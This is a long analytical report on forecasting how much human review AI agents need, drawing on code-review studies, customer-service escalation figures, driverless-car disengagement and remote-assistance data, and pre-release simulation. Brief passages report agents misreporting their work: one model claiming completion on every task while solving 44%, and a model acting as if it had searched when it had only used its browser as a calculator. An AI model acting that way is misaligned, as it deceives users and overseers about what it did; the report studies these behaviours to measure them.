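After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers, reported that the median time in review was more than five times as long in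 its customers' periods of highest AI use as in those of lowest use. That comparison includes the effect of having more code to review, so it doesn't measure the extra time per change.

All these times include waiting. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews, so they may have spent less time on each one while the queue grew. A company that used elapsed time in the formula for monthly hours would overestimate its staffing needs many times over.

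The same reviewers approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience, 36.8% in the second half compared with 30.1% in the first. Yu and colleagues suspect that habit played a part, because approvals rose most among reviewers who began writing fewer comments. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and approving more of it was reasonable if the agents had improved.

Human review of agents' work can increase over time. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that open-source projects merged over half of agents' pull requests without human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% by early 2026, much the same as for human work. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work has a higher rate of independent review than human work if that developer counts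 as an independent reviewer, and a lower rate if not. The developer's reading time counts towards a staffing forecast in either case.

Inaccurate descriptions can slow review further. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests took 55.8 hours on average to merge when the description badly misstated the change, compared with 16.0 hours otherwise. Fewer than 2% had this problem, so it adds little to the average wait.

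### Errors that nobody noticed

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly while human review declined. Automated review may have worked, the code may have been good enough to need less checking, or people may have noticed a smaller share of the errors. Suppose 2% of changes contain a serious error and staff notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If errors double to 4% and staff notice only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes that leave a serious error in the code triples from 1% to 3%.

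An agent's activity logs don't show whether its work is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test in which one model submitted finished work in every trial, so a dashboard would have shown a 100% completion rate, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

A company can get a rough idea of what it is missing by having two people check the same random sample without seeing each other's findings. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is

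12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two people found 16 errors, so about four remain. The method assumes that they search independently and that all errors are equally easy to find, but some real errors are harder to find than others. If only one person in 12 can find a fault, as with the scheduling program in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, two people working separately would both miss it 84% of the time. The estimate of remaining errors would then usually be too low.

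## Field data from customer service and driverless cars, and surveys of teams

Customer service departments record each time an agent hands a conversation to a person, so their data are directly relevant to escalation forecasts. Salesforce (2026) published such data for Agentforce, the platform where its customers run their agents. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the agents escalated a steady 32% of customer conversations, while the number of chats they handled grew 170-fold. During 2025, the average number of skills per agent, such as looking up a record or answering a question, also rose from two to six.

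Even if the escalation rate stays at 32%, people take over more chats as volume grows. If the agents started with 1,000 chats a month, that number would have risen from 320 to 54,400 by the time they had 170,000. Without the agents, staff would probably have handled many of those chats from start to finish, so their total work may still have fallen. Salesforce's rate is also hard to apply to other companies, because it covers all kinds of customer questions in many industries. At that rate, the refund company's 10,000 cases would require 640 hours of review a month, four times the 160 hours in its forecast.

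It isn't clear what grew 170-fold. The announcement refers to the number of chats, while Salesforce's page for the index refers to the share of service sessions that agents handled. If the share grew that much, agents handled less than 0.6% of sessions at the start, so the early escalation rate comes from a tiny and perhaps carefully chosen fraction of them.

Salesforce counted the skills available to each agent, but most routine work still needs only one or two of them. An agent with six skills may spend nearly all its time tracking parcels, so the growth in skills doesn't prove that agents took on harder work without needing more help.

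The data covers only businesses that had active agents in every month of the period. This rule keeps the group of companies constant, so newcomers can't have caused the trend. But it leaves out every company that withdrew its agent, and those companies probably had more trouble than the rest. Suppose 100 companies with equal traffic start using agents. Eighty escalate 32% of their chats and continue, and 20 escalate 60% and give up. The remaining companies average 32%, but a company about to start should expect 37.6%. Salesforce sells the platform, so it gains from a favourable result. Its announcement also doesn't say how many companies were included or how much their results varied, and a forecaster would need to know that variation to judge how far a new deployment might fall from the average.

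### Customers who give up

Salesforce says its agents solve seven out of ten chats without human help. That is roughly the share of chats the agents did not escalate, so it can include chats that customers quit in frustration.

Fin is a customer-service agent sold by the software company Intercom. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* separates three measures that vendors often mix up. The deflection rate is the share of conversations diverted from staff, the containment rate is the share that stay with the AI, and the resolution rate is the share in which the agent solved the customer's problem. A customer who gets a vague answer and leaves counts toward deflection and containment.

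A customer who leaves without asking for more help can also raise Fin's resolution rate. Intercom counts this as an "assumed resolution", in addition to counting chats where the customer confirms that the answer helped. Fin's *Resolution Rate* gives an average of 76% across all Fin customers. Intercom can also charge for a completed procedure that ends in a handoff to a person, so a company can't use its number of billed outcomes to count the chats that needed no staff.

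Definitions of a resolved chat also change. Under an older rule, Zendesk, another vendor, counted a chat as resolved after 72 hours of silence if an AI check had found the reply relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* introduces separate categories for "contained" and "verified" resolutions. The headline rate includes both, and Zendesk warns customers that it may rise as a result. A manager comparing the months before and after the change could mistake this rise for an improvement in the agent.

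*The AI resolution rate gap* (Jovanović, September 2026) examined the public claims of twelve vendors. Ten published a resolution rate, ranging from 60% to 98%. Only three of them defined a resolution, and none gave the number of conversations used to calculate the rate. Jovanović writes for Outlearn, a competing vendor, and also published a count of 29,003 conversations that Outlearn's agents handled.

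| Outcome | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closed the conversation without a person | 13,299 | 45.9% |
| The agent handed it to a person | 1,662 | 5.7% |
| The customer left or stopped replying | 14,042 | 48.4% |

The resolution rate is 45.9% if silence doesn't count as success and 94.3% if it does. The true rate could be below 45.9%, because an agent can close a conversation without solving the problem. Comm100's *What Percentage of Chats Can AI Chatbots Resolve* gives a similar average of 44.8% for its customers' chatbots, but the two figures may use different definitions of resolution. Comm100 also found only a weak link between an industry's resolution rate and its customers' satisfaction.

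Neither the escalation rate nor the share of chats that each company calls solved shows whether Outlearn's or Salesforce's agents leave less work for people. Outlearn's agents have a much lower escalation rate (5.7% against 32%), but Outlearn also calls a smaller share of its chats solved (45.9% against about 68%).

Customers who go silent could easily create more work for staff than the recorded handoffs. In 10,000 conversations with Outlearn's mix of outcomes, the agents would hand 570 to staff and 4,840 customers would go silent. If a quarter of the silent customers later phoned or wrote about the same problem, staff would receive another 1,210 contacts. At 12 minutes each, staff would spend 114 hours on the handoffs and 242 hours on the later contacts.

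A company can avoid this mistake by following each customer across chat, email and phone for a week or so and counting every contact that reaches a person. It should do the same for a group of customers that staff serve from the start, because many of them also come back, as they did on Taobao.

### Counting takeovers in driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much longer public record of human intervention. Since 2014, California has required companies that test such cars to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The reports call this a disengagement. The latest ones cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

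Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* uses the reports to argue that Nuro isn't ready to carry passengers. The advocacy group's figures for three companies are below.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

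The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Using them to rank companies would make Zoox's cars look three times as reliable as Waymo's. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but the 95% confidence interval for its average is still about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement.

A bigger problem is that companies' safety drivers take over for different reasons. The old rule covered every deactivation of the driving system, including routine and precautionary ones. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles in identical cars, and each company's cars fail ten times. One company's drivers take over only for those failures, and the other's also take over 90 times to be safe. The first company would report 100,000 miles per disengagement and the more cautious one 10,000. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell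 us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because teams reported different things.

The companies also drive in different places, and the reports leave out cars operating under a deployment permit. Waymo's cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week across all its cities, so its California test miles for the whole year equal less than a week of its normal driving. The amount of testing changes too. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that total test miles for all companies had fallen by about half in a year, before they doubled again in the latest period.

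Trends within one company are a little safer to interpret than differences between companies. Robohub reports that Waymo's distance per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000 miles in a year, and by 2025 it was over 19,000. But Nuro's fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025, and the totals can't show whether its cars got worse or its tests got harder.

Disengagements also exclude most of the remote help that cars get. A letter from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo remote operator who reported intervening about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The operator was anonymous and the two counts probably cover different events, but a control room staffed on the basis of the official figure would have had far too few people.

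California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped disengagement reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the narrower events that companies must now report: system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. A takeover by a test driver counts as a system failure only if a fault kept the system from driving reliably. The proposed definition of hard braking set a minimum deceleration and duration, which leaves companies less room for judgement.

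An organisation forecasting review burden should copy this change only in part, because a precautionary takeover may reveal little about safety but still uses a person's time. The refund company should record the length and reason for every intervention. It can then use all the interventions to plan staffing and only the genuine failures to judge the agent.

### Remote assistance

A driverless car with no safety driver on board can request advice from remote staff when it is unsure how to proceed. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead.

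The companies also give their remote staff different jobs. At most of them, staff can only advise the car, but Tesla's staff can drive it at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. So even if all seven had answered, one request at Tesla might have meant much more work than one at another company.

Waymo's letter contains the most useful figures. The company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, a fleet of over 3,000 cars, and more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That is about 43 cars for each assistant, but many of the cars are parked or charging. If cars average 20 miles an hour while driving, the fleet's 4 million miles a week means about 1,200 are moving at any moment, or 17 per assistant. That ratio is well above the fan-outs in the robot experiments, partly because Waymo's assistants don't watch particular cars. Each request goes to whoever is free and typically takes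 seconds.

Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, so Waymo would need at least 294 employees working 40 hours each. Those hours average about 1.8 minutes per trip, including time spent waiting for requests. This figure excludes the many other people who support the fleet, such as mechanics and depot workers.

These figures aren't enough to calculate how often the cars need help. If assistants were busy half the time and each request took 30 seconds, they would answer about 1.8 requests per trip. If they were busy 5% of the time, they would answer about one request for every six trips. Waymo must keep some assistants idle so that requests are answered within seconds, so a low request rate could require almost as many staff as a higher one.

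Waymo tracks its cars' requests for help by city and time of day to plan staffing, but treats the rates as trade secrets. It reports that requests per mile have fallen substantially and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. A count of requests would therefore overstate how many answers people give, though an assistant may already have started looking at a request when the car moves on.

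The kind of help can change as well as the amount. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now cause about 6%. These percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. Suppose there were 100 in 2022, of which ten had other causes. If those ten stayed the same, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, interactions with other causes have risen from ten to 94, and staffing needs would be very different. The remaining requests may also take longer to answer if software has removed the simple ones.

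Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can manage their load by reducing the number of available cars, calling in more people or moving requests to another centre. A company that uses AI agents for office work could similarly slow the intake of new cases when its reviewers fall behind. This prevents a long queue, but short waiting times would then partly reflect work the company had turned away or postponed.

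May Mobility gives its remote assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, so a shift of 7 hours 45 minutes contains 6 hours 55 minutes of active work. Covering these breaks would take about 12% more paid hours than a forecast based only on active time.

Remote staff can introduce errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. One incident isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it casts doubt on those assurances.

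Past request rates may also stop applying as a service expands. Waymo's letter described a service in six cities, but by August Waymo was deploying cars in 15. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars kept encountering situations they had no script for. Requests per mile could rise in new cities while falling in old ones. An organisation that extends an agent to another country or product should forecast the new work separately, at least until it has data on that work.

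### How far teams let agents go

Companies that build office agents also decide in advance when a person will step in. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied these decisions in *Measuring Agents in Production* through interviews with 20 teams and an online survey of 306 practitioners. Fourteen of the interviewed teams had an agent in production and six were running a pilot. The main survey results come from 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

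In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers recruited through events, an online course and their professional networks, so the sample isn't representative of all companies. Every question was optional, and several published results come from 53 to 69 answers. With 65 answers, sampling error alone would put the true share between about 57% and 79%.

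Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of systems relied mainly on human evaluation. That includes experts judging whether an agent works well enough, which they can do on a sample before release, so the figure is not the share of agents' results that people checked. About 75% of teams used expert feedback or live comparisons of two versions instead of formal benchmarks, and therefore would have had no benchmark failure rate to put into a forecast.

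The study ended in November 2025, and models can now complete much longer tasks, so the ten-step figure may be out of date. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Newer surveys address questions other than how much supervision agents needed. Customer Experience Dive reports that Salesforce's index drew on answers from almost 5,000 people in seven countries, and that fewer than half of organisations in a survey by the software company Aptean called AI essential to their core work.

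Pan and colleagues interpret the short runs as a deliberate choice by teams that give up some capability to keep control of the agent. Ritchie and colleagues, who tested models on simulated customer-support tasks, think the short runs reflect limits on what agents can do. Both can be true, since a team might well choose to stop an agent after ten steps because longer runs fail more often. By the product formula, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten steps without an error 90% of the time, but 50 steps only 61% of the time.

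Short runs limit how much work a person has to redo, but they require more frequent checks. In the earlier example of a long run, where checking every 32 steps was best, checking every ten would increase the total burden by about 74%. If redoing each step took ten minutes instead of one, ten steps would be the best interval. Ten steps could therefore be a sensible limit for an agent whose mistakes take a long time to undo, but too short a limit for an agent that drafts notes.

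Teams also made review easier by choosing suitable work for their agents. The main users of 52% of the systems were the company's own employees, and interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes mattered less and people were at hand to catch them. Even agents that served outside customers usually assisted an expert, who checked the final result. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, some of them processing requests in hourly or overnight batches, so a reviewer could check the results when convenient.

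These choices make it risky to apply one team's intervention rate to a less restricted agent. If a company moved the 99% agent from ten-step to 50-step jobs without intermediate checks, the agent would be just as reliable at each step, but staff would have four times as many failed jobs to correct per 100 attempted, and each could contain more work to redo.

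## How the forecasts compare with the field data

No published study appears to have forecast the review burden of an agent and then measured it for the same agent after release. Pal and Bhattacharya tested their purchasing forecast on later cases, but with a simulated agent. Chatrath and colleagues held out half of their cases but didn't deploy the systems. A few companies have compared other predictions with live results, and the errors in those predictions give some idea of how far off a staffing forecast could be.

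### Predictions that companies checked after release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI ran the most careful check, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user's message and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers later graded real GPT-5.4 conversations the same way. They fixed their forecasts before looking at those results, though they had updated the method after the release.

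The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 cases where a rate changed at least 1.5-fold and OpenAI's older tests also made a prediction, the simulation was right 12 times and the older tests seven times. But it did not reliably beat the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A company that replaces its agent should also compare its forecast with the old agent's escalation rate, which may be hard to beat.

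The largest error was 21-fold, for a behavior in which GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2. To trace such errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again in the simulation, so any large difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. Without the errors caused by that environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

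OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also describes simulating the tools in about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's staff, because agents depend on their environment even more than chatbots do. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the tool simulator could consult the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network services. According to the paper, the company now uses this kind of simulation before releases. However, the ChatGPT forecasts stop after one reply, so they don't include users interrupting, correcting the model or asking for a person.

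Nubank, a Brazilian bank, has come closest to checking a forecast of escalations. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested its card-support agents on simulated customers. Revisions to one agent cut unnecessary transfers to staff from 22.4% to 16.0% of simulated conversations. In a live trial, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher with the revised agent than with the one it replaced. The two results have different baselines and count different things, so they can't show whether the simulation predicted the size of the improvement.

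Alcobaça and colleagues could directly compare simulated and live failure scores for four versions of the older agent. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would have a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time. The worst version failed 55.6% of checks in simulation and 43.7% in real use. Simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Only 22.4% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89.0% of real customers.

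Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, compared more versions of the same card-delivery agent. Versions that failed fewer offline checks generally had more satisfied customers and needed staff less often. Nubank had already used the offline scores to screen out unpromising versions, so how those would have done with customers is unknown. Another Nubank agent, which explained products, improved on its offline checks, but the share of customers it served without staff fell by 1.5 percentage points because some calls to the language model failed.

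One study, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), tracked human work after an agent's release. As the agent's evaluation scores improved, support tickets about its interviews fell relative to the estimated number of interviews. The study did not forecast the tickets, and it warns against concluding that the evaluation programme caused the fall.

### From a time horizon to an expected failure rate

No direct check is available, so the best comparison is between a capability test and field data from the same period. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 while Anthropic was collecting its Claude Code data. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for the model. METR (2026) reports that its March correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which would raise the failure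 rates for short tasks by at most about a quarter.

The two hazard models from earlier give these failure rates for a horizon of 289 minutes.

| Time a person would need | Failure, constant hazard | Failure, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 27 minutes | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 34% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 90% | 76% |

Both models underestimate the failure rate at 27 minutes, where METR's own curve gives 20%. A shape parameter of about 0.48 would match both of METR's horizons. Because of this gap, Ord had expected a low shape parameter for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when Hamilton's fit put it close to those of the other agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so the failure rate at five minutes could also be near 20%. Before any field data are considered, the forecast failure rate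 for a five-minute task therefore ranges from about 1% to 20%.

Claude Code users interrupted between 5% and 9% of turns, and Salesforce's agents escalated 32% of chats. The 5.9% in the table falls within the range for interruptions, but this doesn't support the declining-hazard model, because the 5.9% and the interruption rate measure different things.

### Three mismatched units

The table uses the time a person would need, while Claude Code's logs record how long the agent ran. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. If Claude were five times as fast, the median turn of 45 seconds would equal 3.75 minutes of human work. The expected failure rate would then be 0.9% under a constant hazard and 5.0% under a declining hazard with a shape parameter of 0.6. At ten times as fast, the rates would be 1.8% and 7.5%. The declining-hazard model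 would again seem to fit, but that result would depend on a guess about speed. The turns also came from several Claude models, and many were fragments of a task.

Users don't always interrupt an agent because it has failed. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and those interruptions occurred in 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. But in the public logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, users also objected to the result after about 46% of turns. The observed failure rate could therefore be anywhere from under 2% to about 50%, depending on which reactions count as evidence of failure.

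METR gives an agent one set of instructions and scores the finished run, whereas a coding session may contain many turns. If a job takes ten turns and each has an independent 5% chance of being interrupted, 40% of jobs will have at least one interruption. This difference between per-turn and per-job rates can also affect staffing models. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses an escalation rate of 1% to 3%, taken from Baumann and colleagues' data. If that is a rate per turn, between 10% and 26% of ten-turn jobs would involve at least one escalation.

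The comparison with Salesforce is also difficult. The two models predict failure rates of 2% and 8% for an eight-minute support chat, which is about the Taobao average. Both rates are far below the 32% of chats that Salesforce's agents escalated. The models would match that figure if the agents' horizon were 14 to 21 minutes, which is 14 to 20 times shorter than Opus 4.5's horizon on software tasks. Such a short horizon is possible, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. But choosing a horizon to match the escalation rate does not test the models.

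### Why interventions and failures diverge

Even if the units matched, the rates would differ, partly because users give better agents harder work. Anthropic reports that people are using Claude Code for more complex and more valuable tasks. Harder work can bring more questions from the agent but less supervision of each action. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On Anthropic's API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones.

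Users also correct some runs before they fail. Suppose an agent working alone would fail 100 of 1,000 runs, but users interrupt 150 runs and rescue 60 that would have failed. The logs then contain 150 interventions and 40 failures, and neither number matches a correct forecast of 100 failures without intervention.

Other interventions come from the product's settings. Claude Code used to ask for approval of every action by default, and users accepted nearly all of these requests. Claude also often paused for reasons unrelated to errors. In 35% of the times it paused on its own, it was offering the user a choice between approaches.

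*Curriculum Brain* (2026), which describes an AI pipeline for school curriculum material, reports that the share of runs escalated to a person fell from 84.2% to 8.5% after a change in configuration. Allowing more attempts before escalation accounted for 17.6 percentage points of the fall. First drafts did not improve, with one of 76 passing both checks before the change and none of 160 afterwards. A forecast based on first-draft quality would not have predicted the fall.

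Operators can make an agent look better by keeping difficult cases away from it. Gupta and colleagues point out that sending hard cases or frustrated customers straight to staff can raise overall satisfaction while reducing the share the agent handles. In the earlier refund example, 5% of cases were disputes. If staff handle all 500, the agent's failure rate falls from 2.95% to 1%. The original forecast would then be about three times the observed rate, but staff would spend 100 hours on disputes that the escalation log doesn't record.

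Field data leave out errors that nobody finds. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used an AI judge to send low-confidence results to experts, and also sampled high-confidence results for checking. Without such a sample, field data could appear to confirm a low forecast because nobody had checked the high-confidence results for errors.

### Why an escalation rate might stay flat

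Salesforce's escalation rate stayed at 32% while the best models' 50% horizon grew from about one hour to about 12 hours, Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6. If escalations came only from failures, the cases stayed the same and the agents' models improved as much as the best models did, the rate should have fallen to about 3% under a constant hazard, or about 8% with a shape parameter of 0.6.

Harder work could cancel out the improvement. Both hazard models depend only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so if tasks and the horizon both become 12 times as long, the failure rate does not change. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) doesn't suggest that tasks grew that much. It reports that the share of work outside the agents' main function rose from 1.3% to 5.9%, and that retail agents still averaged one or two actions for most of the year. Harder cases probably explain at most part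 of the flat rate.

Companies may also have given agents chats that they previously kept for staff. The 170-fold growth in chats is large enough to include many of these. A company might give the agent more kinds of work whenever the escalation rate falls, until the rate rises back to a level that staff can handle. Early correction is a weaker explanation, because most customer chats have no supervisor watching for mistakes.

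Product rules and customers who prefer a person could keep the escalation rate up no matter how good the agent became. Suppose they account for 20 of the 32 percentage points, and the agent's difficulties account for the other 12. Cutting those difficulties by three quarters would lower the rate only to 23%. If new kinds of work then added nine points of escalations, the rate would return to 32%.

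A less obvious explanation is that weak agents may have given wrong answers without asking for help. Better agents could then make far fewer mistakes but escalate just as often, so the escalation rate would not reflect the benefit to customers.

There are other possible explanations. Companies may have kept using older or cheaper models, or managers may have adjusted thresholds to suit available staff numbers. New models may also have escalated more readily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the escalation thresholds of two Qwen3.5 models differed by 25 percentage points. Such changes would have to cancel out across companies to leave the average flat, so they seem a less likely explanation than a mixture of new work, fixed rules and customer requests.

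A company could test these explanations by running the current agent on a fixed sample of its old chats, first with the old escalation settings and then with the new ones. If the escalation rate on old chats falls under both settings while the live rate stays at 32%, the live work has probably become harder. If it falls only under the old settings, the new settings are keeping the rate from falling. The company could also record the reason for every live handoff, to separate those that customers requested from those caused by the agent's difficulties.

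### Whether testing before release can settle the question

Anthropic argues that how independently an agent works depends on the model, the user and the product together. Claude can stop to ask a question, users can change how they supervise it, and the product's design determines which actions need approval. Anthropic concludes that autonomy in use "cannot be fully characterized by pre-deployment evaluations alone".

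As part of its evidence that model ability alone didn't determine how long Claude Code worked per turn, Anthropic notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. Otherwise, it would have expected jumps when new models came out. But users don't all switch models on the same day, and a seven-day average would blur a jump further. The differences between new and experienced users are stronger evidence, because they show people supervising the same product in different ways.

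The argument is convincing against forecasts that test only the model, but testing before release can still be useful. Williams and colleagues included some of the users' influence by starting from real messages, and their forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for those from an older public collection. Even an error of a factor of two could mean hiring one reviewer when the work needs two.

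### Updating the forecast during a rollout

A company can correct its forecast during a staged rollout, while few customers depend on the new version. Nubank starts new versions on 1% to 5% of its traffic and monitors escalations, errors, customer satisfaction and the share of customers served without staff.

One way to combine the forecast with live results is to treat the forecast as if it came from m earlier cases:

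updated rate = (m × forecast rate + live escalations) / (m + live cases)

Suppose the refund company forecast an 8% escalation rate, and its past forecasts of this size typically missed by four percentage points. The forecast then gets the same weight as about 45 observed refunds. In a month at 1% of traffic, the agent handles 100 refunds and escalates 14. Combining the forecast with these results gives a rate of 12.1%, so the company should plan for 243 hours of escalations a month at full volume instead of 160. The next month, at 5% of traffic, the agent escalates 55 of 500 refunds, and the estimate falls to 11.3%, or 225 hours.

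The live cases need to be a random sample of the traffic. If the company starts with its simplest refunds, the formula will assign high confidence to a wrong estimate for disputes. The company should keep separate estimates for different types of case. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* warns that performance on rare cases can decline without visibly changing the average, and recommends being able to reverse a rollout quickly.

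A small rollout provides much more data on escalations than on missed errors, unless staff keep deciding every case, as they did at SF Express. Zha and colleagues could therefore compare the system's decisions with human ones without extra labelling. They suggest letting high-confidence cases skip review as accuracy improves.

Results also become less useful as they age. *Reliability of AI Agents* found that performance changed even without a recorded release. In ChatGPT, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. A company can allow for this by halving the weight of old cases every month, which makes the estimate less precise but quicker to respond to changes.

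Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, people with hundreds of sessions had the highest interruption rates, so a rollout lasting a few weeks would mostly measure how beginners supervise the agent.

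## How review costs enter deployment decisions

To decide whether to release an agent, a company has to compare the forecast review burden with the cost of having people do the work. The agent pays if

R + B + M × W < H

R is the monthly cost of running the agent, B is the cost of the review burden, M is the number of errors that nobody catches, W is the average cost of one such error, and H is the cost of doing all the work by hand.

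Suppose the refund company's clerks need 15 minutes to process a refund by hand, so 10,000 refunds a month take 2,500 hours. Under selective review, the forecast burden is 298 hours, a saving of 2,202 hours. If staff spent 12 minutes checking every refund before it went out, review would take 2,000 hours and the saving would be only 500. Most of the agent's value therefore depends on whether the company can leave refunds unreviewed.

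### Where the refund decision flips

The 298-hour estimate assumes that staff find all 184 wrong refunds. If they find only those that turn up in audits, the burden is 211 hours plus the cost of the 175 errors they miss, which the table measures in hours of work. The table also assumes that a 12-minute check includes fixing any error the reviewer finds, and that clerks working by hand make no mistakes.

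| Cost of one missed error | Selective review | Check everything, catch all errors | Check everything, catch half | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 211 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 hours | 910 | 2,000 | 2,368 | 2,500 |
| 12 hours | 2,308 | 2,000 | 3,104 | 2,500 |
| 20 hours | 3,707 | 2,000 | 3,840 | 2,500 |

With perfect reviewers, the company should switch from selective review to checking everything once a missed error loses it more than about 10 hours. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the company should never check everything. It should use selective review when a missed error loses it up to about 13 hours, and drop the agent above that. Checking everything makes sense only if reviewers catch at least 79% of errors, a rate that most participants in the experiments on human reviewers did not reach.

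At a wage of $30 an hour, 13 hours is about $390. Few wrong refunds would cost that much, so selective review looks safe for ordinary refunds but not for large ones.

The comparison is unfair to the agent if clerks also make mistakes. If they get 1% of refunds wrong, the break-even cost of a missed error rises from 13 hours to about 28. If they get 2% wrong, they make more mistakes by hand than the agent and staff do together, and the agent is cheaper whatever an error costs. A company should therefore audit its current work before deciding how accurate an agent must be.

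Running costs matter less here. At 30 cents a refund, they equal 100 hours of wages a month. According to Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, automated monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent. Even doubling the running cost to 200 hours of wages would lower the break-even cost of a missed error only to about 12 hours.

### Trying a model and redoing its failures

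The refund figures are invented, but OpenAI has published a cost model based on measured review times. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. On a subset of 220 tasks, experts compared each model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes ($361) to complete a task, and an expert needed 109 minutes ($86) to assess the result.

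In the simplest version of the model, a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If M is now the model's running time, R the review time, H the time the work takes by hand and w the chance that the result is good enough, then

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

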